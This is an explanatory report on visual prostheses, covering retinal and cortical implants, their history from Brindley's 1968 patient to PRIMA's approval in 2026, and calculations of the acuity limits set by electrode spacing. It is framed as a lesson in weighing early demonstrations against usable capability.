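# Visual prostheses from laboratory demonstration to daily use, and how to judge early claims of AI capability

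## How visual prostheses work and what has been built

A visual prosthesis is an implanted device that electrically stimulates the visual system so that a blind person perceives light. Retinal implants stimulate surviving cells of the retina, either from on top of it (epiretinal) or beneath it (subretinal). Cortical implants bypass the eye and optic nerve and stimulate the visual cortex at the back of the brain. Work on such devices goes back to the 1950s (Lewis, Ayton and colleagues, 2016, *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness*). People first saw spots of light through an implanted electrode array in the 1960s. European regulators approved the first retinal implant for sale in 2011. None of the retinal implants approved before 2026 is still made.

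That history makes the field a good case for asking how well a first success predicts eventual use. In the early experiments, blind volunteers saw light and some of them identified letters, but it took decades to learn whether people would use the devices in daily life. Anyone judging an early claim about artificial intelligence faces the same question with a much shorter record. For the implants, the answer starts with anatomy, because the cause of a person's blindness determines which devices could help.

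### From the eye to the visual cortex

The photoreceptors (rods and cones) at the back of the retina turn light into electrical signals. These signals pass to the bipolar cells in the middle of the retina and then to the ganglion cells at its front surface. The long fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries the signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. From there they reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, which sends them to other areas for further processing.

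The retina heavily compresses an image before the optic nerve carries it to the brain. According to Fernandez (2018), in *Development of visual Neuroprostheses*, about 120 million rods and 6 million cones converge on some 1.2 million ganglion cells, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one. An implant that skips a stage of the visual pathway also skips that stage's processing.

A break in the visual pathway causes blindness, and an implant has to stimulate neurons beyond that break. Fernandez and Normann write in *Introduction To Visual Prostheses* that the only requirement is contact with neural elements that still function. The location of those elements depends on the disease.

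Retinitis pigmentosa is a group of inherited diseases in which the photoreceptors die. People usually lose night vision and the edges of their visual field first. *An update on visual prosthesis* (Ramirez, Drew-Bear and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 82,500 and 110,000 people in the United States have it or a related disorder. The rest of the retina survives only in part. *Retinal Prostheses and Artificial Vision* (Özmert and Arslan, 2019) cites tissue studies in which the macula, the central part of the retina, kept 78 to 88% of the layer that contains the bipolar cells but only about 30% of the ganglion cell layer.

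Geographic atrophy, the advanced form of dry age-related macular degeneration, also kills photoreceptors, but in the macula, which leaves a blind patch in the middle of the visual field and fairly good sight around it. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues estimate in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025) that it affects about 5 million people worldwide. The downstream cells survive better here, and Özmert and Arslan put ganglion cell survival in macular degeneration at 93%. But Lewis and colleagues argued that an implant would need to provide better acuity than the devices of 2016 could offer to justify the surgery and the risk to the sight these patients still had.

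Glaucoma and optic nerve damage, by contrast, destroy the ganglion cells or their fibres, so signals from the retina cannot reach the brain. A cortical implant could in principle help these patients, and people who have lost their eyes, if their visual cortex still works. However, implanting it requires brain surgery on people whose lives are not in danger.

### A camera-based system, step by step

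Most visual prostheses share the same outer parts: a camera, a processor and a link to the implant. Argus II, an epiretinal implant from the Californian company Second Sight, is the best documented. It works like this:

1. A small camera in the bridge of a pair of glasses films the scene and sends the video down a cable to a processor on the wearer's belt.
2. The processor cuts the picture down to a coarse map of brightness and converts the map into stimulation commands, using settings tuned to that one patient.
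3. A coil on the arm of the glasses transmits the commands, along with power, by radio to a second coil that surgeons have stitched to the white of the eye.
4. Electronics next to that coil decode the commands and send pulses through a cable into the eye, where a tack holds a grid of 60 platinum electrodes (6 by 10) against the retina.
5. The pulses excite ganglion cells, the optic nerve carries their signals to the brain, and the wearer sees phosphenes.

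A phosphene is a spot or patch of light that a person sees when something other than light entering the eye stimulates the visual system. Most are white and round or oval, and they vary in size. The designers of every visual prosthesis hope that enough separate phosphenes, in the right places, will form a shape.

Each Argus II electrode is 200 micrometres (µm) across and the body of a ganglion cell about 15 µm, so one electrode activates many cells, along with fibres passing by from elsewhere in the retina. As a result, the wearer tends to see a streak instead of a dot. Electrode spacing, the distance between the centres of neighbouring electrodes, also limits the detail. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a spacing of 575 µm for Argus II, while the earlier *Reading Visual Braille with a Retinal Prosthesis* gives 525 µm.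 The whole grid covers about 11 by 19 degrees of the visual field. Because the camera sits on the glasses, moving the eyes does not move the picture, so wearers have to turn their heads to scan a room.

About two weeks after surgery, specialists set up the implant by finding the weakest and strongest usable current for each electrode. A month after that, the patient starts what Özmert and Arslan describe as a long and difficult course of rehabilitation to learn what the phosphenes mean. To be eligible, they write, patients had to be 25 or over, have severe degeneration of the outer retina and no more than light perception, and have seen shapes before they lost their sight.

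Cortical implants keep the camera and processor but place the electrodes on or in the brain. Orion, from Second Sight's successor Cortigent, has 60 electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. The intracortical device from the Illinois Institute of Technology uses small wireless modules, each with 16 penetrating electrodes. Fernandez and Normann report that penetrating electrodes can excite neurons with 10 to 30 microamperes, about a thousandth of what large surface electrodes need. Surface electrodes typically had to be more than 4 mm apart before people saw two phosphenes, according to Zhou and colleagues. With penetrating electrodes, one blind volunteer in a Spanish study saw separate phosphenes from electrodes only 0.4 mm apart. This result comes from one person over six months, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to chance. V1 also devotes a disproportionate share of its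 area to the centre of gaze, which should help with fine detail, though much of that area lies inside a deep fold where surgeons have trouble placing electrodes.

### A light-powered chip under the retina

PRIMA, from the American company Science Corporation, is a square of silicon 2 mm wide and 30 µm thick, which surgeons slide under the retina where the photoreceptors have died. Its 378 pixels, each 100 µm wide, work like solar cells, so it needs no cable or battery in the eye.

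A camera on the glasses still films the scene and a pocket processor still adjusts the picture, but a projector in the glasses then sends the processed image through the pupil onto the chip. In each lit pixel, two photodiodes produce a current that flows between a central electrode and a mesh around the pixel's edge, stimulating nearby bipolar cells. The projector flashes 30 times a second, and longer flashes (up to 9.8 milliseconds) look brighter.

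*Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* gives two reasons for using a projector rather than relying on the image the eye already focuses on the retina. Ambient light is much too weak to drive the pixels, and the current has to come in pulses to keep the electric charge balanced. The projector therefore uses intense pulsed light at 880 nanometres, in the near infrared, which the patient's remaining photoreceptors cannot detect.

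The chip stimulates bipolar cells, so some of the retina's own processing still takes place. Wearers can move their eyes across the projected image, and the clear lens of the glasses does not block their natural side vision. The chip lets them see a small black-and-white patch. Max Hodak, the company's chief executive, compared it to looking through a drinking straw, according to IT之家's *Neuralink前总裁的视力芯片，让遗传性眼病患者重新读出了单词* (2026).

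The design suits diseases that kill photoreceptors and spare the inner retina. Its main trial enrolled people aged 60 or over with geographic atrophy in both eyes. The company has since tried it in Stargardt disease, an inherited loss of central vision, with a first patient in Sydney in May 2026.

Another subretinal implant, the German Alpha IMS, used 1,500 photodiodes instead of a camera. They picked up light focused by the eye's own lens, and a cable from a coil behind the ear supplied the power to amplify the signal.

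### Acuity, functional vision and usable capability

Visual acuity is the fineness of detail that a person can make out. The familiar notation 20/200 means that someone has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 200. Researchers mostly use logMAR, the base-10 logarithm of the smallest angle a person can resolve, in sixtieths of a degree. For an acuity of 20/x it comes to

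logMAR = log₁₀(x / 20)

so normal sight (20/20) scores 0, 20/200 scores 1.0, and higher is worse. A difference of 0.1 equals five letters on the standard chart, and a difference of 0.3 means that letters have to be twice as large. To enter the main PRIMA trial a patient needed a score of 1.2 or worse in the eye to be treated, about 20/320. The best acuity that anyone reached with Argus II was 1.8, about 20/1260, at which letters have to be some 63 times normal size.

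Functional vision is what a person can do with sight in ordinary tasks, such as finding a door or a cup on a table. It may not improve with acuity. Lewis and colleagues noted that the retinal implants tested by 2016 gave fairly similar results on practical tasks despite differing in acuity. They also cite a survey of people who received cortical implants from the American researcher William Dobelle. Some saw 119 phosphenes and others only seven, and people across the whole range reported benefits. Self-reports from a small group are weak evidence of how large the benefit was, but they are evidence against using the number of phosphenes to measure usefulness.

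This report also distinguishes demonstrations from usable capabilities. A demonstration shows that something works at least once, under conditions its presenters have chosen. A usable capability is one that the intended users rely on in ordinary conditions, for as long as they need it, at an expense and burden they can accept. The Illinois device has been demonstrated but is not yet a usable capability. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center announced its third successful implantation, as Laws (2026) reported in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*. Success meant that the surgeons had placed 34 modules with 544 electrodes where they had planned to. The first volunteer received the implant in 2022, but the system does not let anyone read or go without a cane. Philip Troyk, who leads the project, said the next step was to move it out of the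 laboratory and into "the users' activities of daily living".

### The main devices

Most of the dates and electrode counts in the following table come from Ramirez and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues. The first arrays listed are those of Giles Brindley, a British physiologist.

| Device | Site | Electrodes or pixels | First human use | Approval for sale | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
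| Brindley's arrays | Surface of visual cortex | 80 in the first | Reported 1968 | None | Research only |
| Dobelle's arrays | Surface of visual cortex | 64 | Reported 1974 | None | No longer made |
| Argus I | On the retina | 16 | 2002 | None | Replaced by Argus II |
| Argus II | On the retina | 60 | Trial from 2007 | Europe 2011, US 2013 | Discontinued 2019 |
| Alpha IMS | Under the retina | 1,500 | By 2013 | Europe 2013 | Replaced by Alpha AMS |
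| Alpha AMS | Under the retina | 1,600 | By 2016 | Europe 2016 | Maker dissolved 2019 |
| IRIS II | On the retina | 150 | 2016 | Europe 2016 | Discontinued 2018 |
| PRIMA | Under the retina | 378 | 2017 | Europe 2026 | On sale in Europe |
| Orion | Surface of visual cortex | 60 | Trial opened 2017 | None | Larger trial planned |
| Illinois device | Inside visual cortex | 400 to 544 | 2022 | None | Early trial, three people |
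| Blindsight | Inside visual cortex | 3,072 in an early system from its maker | None yet | None | First implant "soon" |

Few people have received a visual prosthesis. About 400 received Argus II, the most widely used device, and Ramirez and colleagues put the total for all visual prostheses at just over 500 in 2023.

"Approval" can mean different things. Argus II reached the American market under a humanitarian device exemption, a route for devices that treat small groups of patients. According to Stan (2026), in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, Science Corporation is seeking the same exemption for PRIMA, and the implant's European approval of July 2026 allows sales in 30 countries. Reviews can get approval status wrong, as Fernandez did in 2018 by listing PRIMA among the approved systems.

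Blindsight, from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, has a "breakthrough" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, which is not the same as approval. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not mean that the device has proved safe or effective, as zhangguanghua (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*. The same article describes the implant as a source of basic vision even for people blind from birth, but no human results support that so far. As of 4 December 2026, the first implantation had been promised but had not taken place, according to Delgado (2026) in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*.

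## What the first demonstrations showed and what was inferred from them

Unlike Blindsight, the older implants have been tested in people. The first step in checking those results is to write down what the researchers observed, in whom and under what conditions, before considering what they expected to follow.

Surgeons knew long before the first implant that current applied to the back of the brain makes people see light. In the 1920s German neurosurgeons stimulated the visual cortex of awake patients, who described motionless dots on the side of their visual field opposite the stimulation (Girvin, 1988, *Current Status of Artificial Vision by Electrocortical Stimulation*). In 1955 an inventor named Shaw patented a way of linking a photocell to electrodes on the visual cortex. Button and Putnam tried something similar in 1962, passing fine wires into the visual cortex of three people through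 small holes in the skull. One of the three, holding a photocell, could follow a light source. *Contemporary approaches to visual prostheses* (Mirochnik and Pezaris, 2019) credits the pair with showing that separate wires could produce separate phosphenes.

### Brindley's first patient

In 1964 Giles Brindley estimated, as Girvin reports it, that 50 suitably placed points of light, each simply on or off, would let a blind reader take in ten letters in one pause of the eyes, and that 600 would allow a normal reading rate. Fifty lights for ten letters is five per letter. Five on/off lights have 32 combinations, just enough for an alphabet of 26. Unless the reader can guess from context, that leaves little room for lights that fail, merge or appear in the wrong place.

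Brindley and a surgeon, Lewin, then placed 80 electrodes over the right visual cortex of a blind woman aged 52. Radio receivers drove the electrodes, so no wire had to cross the skin. Brindley and Lewin (1968), in *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex*, reported these observations among others:

- A single electrode usually produced one very small spot of white light, always in the same place in the left half of her visual field. Some electrodes produced several spots or a small cloud.
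- With weak stimuli, the spots appeared roughly where maps based on old war wounds predicted. Stronger stimuli added extra spots, in positions that were roughly upside down on the same map.
- She could easily tell apart the phosphenes from electrodes 2.4 mm apart.
- When the researchers stimulated several electrodes at once, she saw simple patterns that they could predict.
- The phosphenes moved when she moved her eyes. After strong stimulation they sometimes lasted for up to two minutes.

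Brindley and Lewin wrote that their findings "strongly" suggested that "it will be possible, by improving our prototype, to make a useful prosthesis".

The observations do not include reading a word, finding a doorway or recognising an object. A useful prosthesis would require other patients to see phosphenes as small and steady as hers, large numbers of phosphenes to combine as predictably as the first few did, and the hardware to last. One patient could not settle any of this, and she may have been a favourable case, because her 2.4 mm is well under the 4 mm that Zhou and colleagues give as typical for electrodes on the surface of the brain.

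Brindley's second patient, a 64-year-old man who had been blind for 30 years, received an implant over both sides of the visual cortex in 1972. His phosphenes were so large that the team could make little use of them. Brindley later gave the first patient a new implant, also over both sides, but according to Girvin, the team had published only fragments about it by 1988. Lewis and colleagues write that each of Brindley's three prototypes successfully produced large numbers of phosphenes. Both accounts can be right, because an implant can produce many phosphenes that are of little use.

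The 2022 review *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* mentions a word-reading test in which a patient of Brindley's read at most 8.5 characters a minute. The 1968 array had 80 electrodes, more than the 50 channels in the 1964 estimate, but that estimate was calculated for ideal lights in suitable places, and nobody had yet produced 50 of those. An array on one side of the brain produces phosphenes in only half of the visual field, and their exact positions depend on the patient's cortex. Some electrodes may also give no usable phosphene.

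### A partial replication in Los Angeles

Another team soon tried to repeat the result in three patients who had normal sight and needed brain surgery for other reasons (Talalla, Bullara and Pudenz, 1974, *Electrical Stimulation of the Human Visual Cortex*). Each patient received two sheets of 18 platinum electrodes, one over the rearmost tip of the brain and the other over the calcarine cortex, the part of the visual cortex around a deep fold on the inner side of the hemisphere. The team stimulated the electrodes on the first three days after the operation.

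The results matched much of what Brindley and Lewin had reported. Most of the 36 electrodes produced phosphenes repeatedly in the same positions. The rear electrodes gave a phosphene in the centre of the visual field, and those on the calcarine cortex gave one in the expected quadrant on the opposite side. The phosphenes differed in some aspects of their appearance. These patients saw reds, yellows, blues and greens as well as white, and most of their phosphenes looked like discs the size of an American quarter.

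However, the team could not convincingly produce more than one phosphene at a time, so they could not make even the simplest pattern. They chose electrodes that produced phosphenes far apart when stimulated one at a time, then stimulated them together and in sequence. One patient's phosphenes could last six minutes, but a brighter phosphene always made the existing one disappear, even when the two were far apart.

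The reason is not obvious. The researchers had limited the current to between 0.75 and 3 milliamperes because of earlier work on how current affects the blood-brain barrier. Yet this was enough to produce single phosphenes reliably, so weak current is at best part of the explanation. The patients could see, unlike Brindley's, but another group obtained patterns from sighted patients in the same year. Recent surgery may have played a part. By the end of 1974, the evidence for single phosphenes was solid, but the evidence for patterns, which a prosthesis depends on, was fragile.

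### Dobelle's surgical experiments and the Braille result

The other group was William Dobelle's, at the University of Utah. Dobelle set out to follow Brindley and began in 1970 with sighted people who were having tumours and other lesions removed from the visual cortex under local anaesthetic. There were 37 of them, according to The Baltic Times' *Artificial eyes make Franklin's vision a reality*.

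In *Phosphenes produced by electrical stimulation of human occipital cortex*, Dobelle and Mladejovsky (1974) described phosphenes that ranged in size from "a star in the sky" to a large coin at arm's length. Patients could usually distinguish the phosphenes produced by electrodes 3 mm apart, a spacing that seemed close to the limit. The phosphenes faded after 10 to 15 seconds of continuous stimulation. Patients recognised patterns of up to four phosphenes, though they also reported "a variety of complex interactions". Girvin explains that when several phosphenes appear together, unwanted extra ones may join them or some may vanish, so they do not add up like pixels on a screen.

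None of these patients saw the very large phosphenes of Brindley's second patient, and Dobelle and Mladejovsky suspected that long blindness might be why. They concluded that future work had to concentrate on blind volunteers, partly to test this and partly because complex patterns take more time than a single operation allows. This modest conclusion fitted the evidence. A more hopeful paper in *Science* the same year, on the first two blind volunteers, was subtitled "electrical stimulation of visual cortex offers hope for a functional prosthesis". Those two volunteers had taken part for 72 hours in 1973 and confirmed many of Brindley's observations. A third, who had electrodes for seven days in 1974, provided very little useful information.

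In 1975 the team gave two more blind volunteers each a 72-pin carbon connector that passed through the scalp. Nobody expected the connectors to last more than a few months. One came out after three months, but the other stayed in for over ten years, a rare case in this history of hardware lasting longer than expected. The team was able to keep experimenting with it for a decade, in sessions of about two hours.

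This work produced the Braille result of 1976. Braille forms each letter from a cell of six dots, so the researchers chose six suitably arranged phosphenes to serve as a cell. The volunteer read faster and more accurately this way than by touch, and could distinguish up to four cells a second without blurring.

The Braille result was a real achievement under narrow conditions. The volunteer read ordinary Braille poorly, so his ordinary reading was a weak baseline. The experimenters supplied the letters directly, without a camera. Six phosphenes are enough for Braille because the reader has already learned a code, but reading print would require phosphenes to form the shapes of letters. When the volunteer used a television camera, which he steered with a joystick, he could reportedly tell whether an inch-wide white line on a black background was horizontal or vertical.

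Girvin, who had worked with Dobelle's group for a decade and a half, wrote in 1988 that "no useful device has been devised as yet". The judgement carries some weight because it came from inside the programme. Girvin also thought that the programme's early goal of enabling blind people to read had lost much of its point. Computers with speech synthesisers could already read text aloud to them, and what they most needed from a prosthesis was help in getting around. On this view, even a much better Braille result would not have met their main need. Girvin still expected significant advances by the end of the century, provided that large teams from several disciplines took on the work.

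### From one volunteer to paying patients

Dobelle was more optimistic. In *Artificial Vision for the Blind: The Summit May Be Closer Than You Think* (1994), he proposed a portable system with a computer on the wearer's belt.

In 2000 Dobelle published a paper on a man called Jerry, one of two volunteers who had received implants in New York in 1978. Jerry's electrodes were now connected to a television camera and a computer, and he could perform some plainly visual tasks. Dobelle said that Jerry could recognise a two-inch letter from five feet away. That letter is about 23 times as large as the smallest that a person with normal sight can read at that distance, so his acuity was roughly 20/460. This would be much better than the 20/1260 later recorded with Argus II, but the two figures come from different tests. Dobelle's figure also comes from a single patient, who had had his implant for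 more than twenty years.

A writer for the US National Federation of the Blind considered the technology scientifically sound but worried that a popular news story "proclaiming artificial vision" could harm blind people in the near term. The Baltic Times reported that Dobelle expected to begin limited commercial sales soon.

The sales took place in Portugal. Scientific American's *Bionic Eye Tech Learns Its ABCs* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had banned the operation because nobody had proved it safe. The first patient, in 2002, was Jens Naumann, who had lost both eyes to flying metal by the age of 20. He saw 19 "pixels" and managed to drive a car, which put him on the cover of *Wired*, according to the Neural Implant podcast (2017). After a few months the device degraded and his sight faded.

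Sixteen people had the operation, at their own expense. The last was Cheri Robertson, from Missouri, whose return home made headlines (Ergoweb, *Bionic Vision*). Dobelle died in 2004 while Robertson was still in hospital, and the project ended. Naumann said of the 16 cases, "Nothing was ever written and documented," in a newspaper report shared by a forum user (edward, 2014, *Man's high-tech paradise lost*). Surgeons eventually removed Naumann's implant.

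Much of what is known about the group comes from interviews conducted years later. Lane, Nitsch and Troyk (2015), in *Participant perspectives from a cortical vision implant study*, spoke to thirteen people. Stephan, Troyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*, report that the interviews covered 12 of the 16 recipients, with relatives answering for some of them. The stimulation had caused generalised seizures, which involve the whole brain, in three of the 12. Lewis and colleagues also mention infections and system failures. Nobody published measurements from the time that could be used to check the benefits some recipients reported.

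The missing records matter because the field is so small. Stephan and colleagues know of 40 people who have ever had implants in this part of the brain. Stimulation caused seizures in eight of them, and one seizure was fatal. Dobelle's 16 patients could have supplied the best evidence of their time on whether a cortical implant helps people in daily life, but the published evidence for selling the device rested largely on one man.

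### Electrodes inside the cortex

By the 1980s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were trying a different kind of electrode, thin enough to penetrate the cortex. Schmidt, Bak and colleagues implanted 38 of these for four months in a 42-year-old woman who had been totally blind from glaucoma for 22 years (*Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind*, 1996).

Of the 38 microelectrodes, 34 produced phosphenes. Most needed less than 25 microamperes, compared with an average of 1.8 milliamperes for the surface electrodes in Dobelle's long-term experiments. Microelectrodes half a millimetre apart produced separate phosphenes, but those a quarter of a millimetre apart typically did not. The phosphenes ranged in size from a pinpoint to a five-cent coin held at arm's length, and the woman saw up to six at once.

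Girvin had suspected that phosphenes would be larger the longer a person had been blind, but this woman still saw small ones after 22 years of blindness. Lewis and colleagues add that stimulating the surface of her cortex had produced no phosphenes. The type of electrode may therefore matter more than the years of blindness, although one patient is not enough to establish that. Girvin also believed, based on one of Button and Putnam's patients and on personal observation, that stimulation would not make people blind from birth see any light.

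Schmidt and colleagues called their results encouraging, but wrote that researchers would have to test complex images in more blind people before establishing that such a prosthesis was feasible. Brindley and Lewin had drawn a bolder conclusion from a cruder device 28 years earlier. Each study had only one patient and neither tested an everyday task, so the later team's caution fit the evidence better.

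Most of the woman's phosphenes were in a small part of her visual field, which would make it hard to form a wide picture. Stimulation also caused a safety problem. After the team stopped stimulating one electrode, a small grey-white phosphene kept growing, flickered in colours and eventually covered half of her visual field for several minutes. She enjoyed watching it. The same thing happened when the team tried that electrode weeks later, and they then stopped using it. Stephan and colleagues describe the episode as a focal seizure, which starts in one part of the brain.

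The lingering phosphenes in the earlier studies may have had a similar cause. Brindley and Lewin reported them as a property of phosphenes, as did Talalla and colleagues. In the Illinois trial, Stephan and colleagues found that a seizure was more likely when abnormal brain activity continued for more than two or three seconds after stimulation and the phosphene persisted with it. They know of only four studies that recorded brain activity during such stimulation, so the question probably can't be settled now for the patients of 1968 and 1974. This is a reason to record odd details even when nobody can yet interpret them.

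### The first retinal stimulations and Argus I

Work on the retina also started early, with a prototype stimulator in 1956, but for decades researchers focused more on the cortex. In 1988 Girvin ruled out the retina as a site, even though it was the easiest to reach, because most blind people had lost the pathways that a retinal implant would need. Girvin was right that only a minority of blind people had surviving ganglion cells, but the first visual prosthesis to win approval was a retinal implant for those patients.

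In 1991 surgeons briefly stimulated the retina of a blind patient in an operating room. StatNano (2022), reposting an article from *IEEE Spectrum*, traces the company Second Sight to that experiment. Mark Humayun, an eye surgeon, and colleagues ran more of these short tests during the 1990s. Such a test can show that a damaged retina still responds to current and that the patient sees light. Because it ends with the operation, it cannot show whether electrodes can stay in the eye safely or whether the patient could learn to use the sensations they produce.

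Argus I, which had 16 electrodes, was the first step towards an answer. Its first user, in 2002, was a 74-year-old man. Discover magazine reported that he could tell whether an object was in his field of view and locate a person in a room, and was still learning to interpret the signals. Humayun said that "even a little bit of vision can be very useful" to someone who has been totally blind. Brindley and Lewin had also used the word "useful" in their conclusion. Here it at least referred to something a person might want to do, though the evidence was an early account from the team that had built the device.

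### How the inferences turned out

The table counts an inference about usefulness as borne out only where a usable capability followed, and it notes approval for sale separately.

| Observed | Inferred | When, if ever, borne out |
|---|---|---|
| 1964: no patient; a calculation about ideal points of light | 50 channels for ten letters at a glance, 600 for normal reading | Not so far. The best reported rate with a Brindley implant was 8.5 characters a minute |
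| 1968: one blind woman saw small white phosphenes and simple patterns | An improved prototype would be a useful prosthesis | Not by December 2026. No cortical implant has approval for sale |
| 1974, Los Angeles: three sighted patients saw single phosphenes but never two at once | Single phosphenes are repeatable; patterns may not be | Single phosphenes: confirmed many times. Patterns: four phosphenes in 1974 and six at once by 1996, in other hands |
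| 1974, Utah: sighted surgical patients recognised patterns of up to four phosphenes; two blind volunteers confirmed many of Brindley's findings | Hope for a functional prosthesis | Not by December 2026 |
| 1976: one blind volunteer read Braille through six phosphenes, faster than by touch | Phosphenes can carry text | At once, in the laboratory. It never became an everyday reading aid |
| 2000: one man with a 1978 implant recognised large letters through a camera | The system was ready for limited sale | Sold from 2002, but the first buyer's device degraded within months and the project ended in 2004 |
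| 1996: 34 of 38 microelectrodes gave phosphenes in one blind woman over four months | Encouraging, but feasibility not yet established | In part. A later volunteer with 96 electrodes recognised five letters; no device is in everyday use |
| 1990s: blind patients saw light during brief stimulation of the retina | A retinal implant could work | Long-term implant in 2002, first approval for sale in 2011 |
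| 2002: a man with 16 electrodes detected objects and located a person | A little artificial sight would be useful | Approval came in 2011 with the 60-electrode Argus II. Reliance in daily life needs separate evidence |

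## Calculating the best vision an implant could give

Brindley's 1964 estimate assumed ideal lights, but it was sound to calculate what an implant could do before anyone built one. An implant's design and the surrounding anatomy limit the detail it can convey, and an evaluator can calculate that limit before looking at any patient's results. A result above the limit needs an explanation, and a promise far above it needs a reason to think the limit will rise.

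### The limit set by electrode spacing

On the 20/20 line of an eye chart, the strokes of each letter and the gaps between them are one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) wide. The strokes on the 20/200 line are ten times as wide. To show a letter, an implant needs at least one electrode for a stroke and another for the gap beside it, so the narrowest stroke it can show is as wide as the electrode spacing.

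Turning that distance into an angle takes one more number, the width of a degree on the retina. *Quasi-Monopolar Stimulation*, a study of electrode layouts, uses about 280 µm, while *Intraocular Micro-LED Epiretinal Projection for Anterior Segment Blindness* uses 290 µm. At 288 µm, an arcminute covers 4.8 µm of retina, and the calculation is

smallest stroke (arcminutes) = 60 × spacing (µm) / 288

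acuity = 20 / (20 × smallest stroke)

For PRIMA's 100 µm pixels, the smallest stroke is 60 × 100 / 288 = 20.8 arcminutes, so the best possible acuity is 20/417, or logMAR 1.32. Using 280 or 290 µm per degree instead of 288 would only change this to 20/429 or 20/414.

| Implant or target | Spacing | Smallest stroke | Acuity limit | logMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus II, larger published spacing | 575 µm | 120 arcmin | 20/2400 | 2.08 |
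| Argus II, smaller published spacing | 525 µm | 109 arcmin | 20/2190 | 2.04 |
| PRIMA | 100 µm | 20.8 arcmin | 20/417 | 1.32 |
| Alpha IMS, assuming 70 µm | 70 µm | 14.6 arcmin | 20/292 | 1.16 |
| Needed for 20/200 | 48 µm | 10 arcmin | 20/200 | 1.0 |
| Needed for 20/20 | 4.8 µm | 1 arcmin | 20/20 | 0 |

An acuity of 20/200 is the threshold of legal blindness in the United States. PRIMA's patients can also compare an implant with their remaining side vision, which is typically no worse than 20/400, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Electronic photoreceptors enable prosthetic visual acuity matching the natural resolution in rats*. They argue that an implant has to do much better than this before large numbers of patients will want it. The acuity limit set by PRIMA's spacing is about the same as these patients' side vision, though the implant works in a part of the visual field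 where they have lost all sight.

The limit applies to a single still picture at normal size. The best acuity recorded with Argus II, 20/1260, corresponds to a stroke of about 300 µm on the retina, little more than half the distance between its electrodes. Head movement probably explains how a wearer could see such fine detail. When a wearer sweeps the camera across a pattern, each electrode samples several places in turn, and the wearer can combine the samples. Zooming the camera in also gets round the limit, but shows less of the scene.

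That drawback is considerable because the implants are small. PRIMA's 2 mm chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field and is at most 20 pixels across. The smallest readable letter is five pixels wide, plus one for the space after it, so the chip fits about three letters at a time.

Designers want to improve acuity and field of view together. *Design and validation of a foldable and photovoltaic wide-field epiretinal prosthesis* describes POLYRETINA, an experimental implant with 2,215 pixels across 46 degrees, and gives 30 degrees as the field a person needs to get around adequately. A square field 30 degrees wide at 20/200 acuity would need 180 pixels on each side, or 32,400 in all. Halving the pixel spacing would quadruple that number.

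### Why retinal implants can miss the limit

PRIMA patients come very close to their spacing limit, with a measured acuity of 20/418 (Jensen, Ly and colleagues, 2026, *Maximizing the fidelity of a photovoltaic subretinal prosthesis for human patients*). Alpha IMS fell short of its limit, with a best acuity of 20/546 (Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues, 2019, *A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts*). That acuity corresponds to a letter stroke about 130 µm wide, nearly twice the assumed spacing.

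One reason for such a shortfall is that current from a lit pixel can spread into the tissue above its dark neighbour, filling in the gap between two strokes. Wang and colleagues simulated a striped pattern on a chip with 40 µm pixels and no return electrodes inside the pixels. The contrast between bright and dark rows fell below 30%. When they charged the dark pixels beforehand so that they drained the stray current, the contrast rose to 100%.

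The mesh around each PRIMA pixel is a return electrode, which limits the current's spread. It also keeps the current close to the chip's surface, and the smaller the pixel, the less deeply the current reaches into the retina. Jensen and colleagues report that in people, the current must cross a layer of debris about 25 to 55 µm thick to get from the chip to the bipolar cells.

They simulated how this affects flat chips with finer pixels. With 37 µm of debris, the smallest gap a chip could resolve was 62 µm with 50 µm pixels and 73 µm with 20 µm pixels, so shrinking the pixels beyond a certain point made the picture worse. Based on pixel spacing alone, the 20 µm chip should reach about 20/80 vision, but the simulated gap corresponds to about 20/300.

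Rats do not have this debris layer, so their results look better. Wang and colleagues found that blind rats with 40 µm pixels resolved stripes 34 µm wide, which matches the distance between rows in a honeycomb grid of such pixels. Rats with 20 µm pixels resolved 28 µm stripes, the limit of a rat's natural sight. An earlier study, *Characteristics of prosthetic vision in rats*, found a resolution of 48 µm, equivalent to 20/192 in a human eye, with 55 µm pixels. Both studies measured resolution from electrical responses in the brain. These experiments show that the electronics can deliver fine detail when the retina lies directly on the chip, which it does not in patients.

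Implants on top of the retina also leave a gap, because a stiff array does not follow the curve of the eye exactly. Naidu, Ghani and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the electrode array-retina gap distance on visual function in patients*, measured this gap in five people with Argus II and did not find the link they expected between smaller gaps and better vision. The patient with the largest average gap improved most at touching a white square on a screen, and the patient whose array touched the retina throughout did worse with the device on. They also did not see the effect found in earlier work, that electrodes in close contact need less current, but three of their five patients had only one threshold measurement. Touching a square requires little fine detail, so the study is better evidence about locating objects than about acuity.

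### How dots become streaks

Argus II wearers tend to see streaks because the electrodes also excite passing ganglion cell fibres, or axons. The brain cannot tell where along an axon a signal began, so it treats the signal as coming from the cell body, which may be hundreds of micrometres away, and the person sees light there too. Because neighbouring axons run side by side, a single electrode can produce a line or a wedge.

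Beyeler and colleagues tested this explanation with four blind people, one with Argus I and three with Argus II. Each participant drew what they saw when a single electrode was active, five times per electrode. The team estimated the paths of each person's axons from a map based on photographs of 55 other eyes. They then compared two models for predicting the drawings. The "scoreboard" model assumes each electrode produces a round spot of light. The axon model lets the excitation spread further along the axons than across them.

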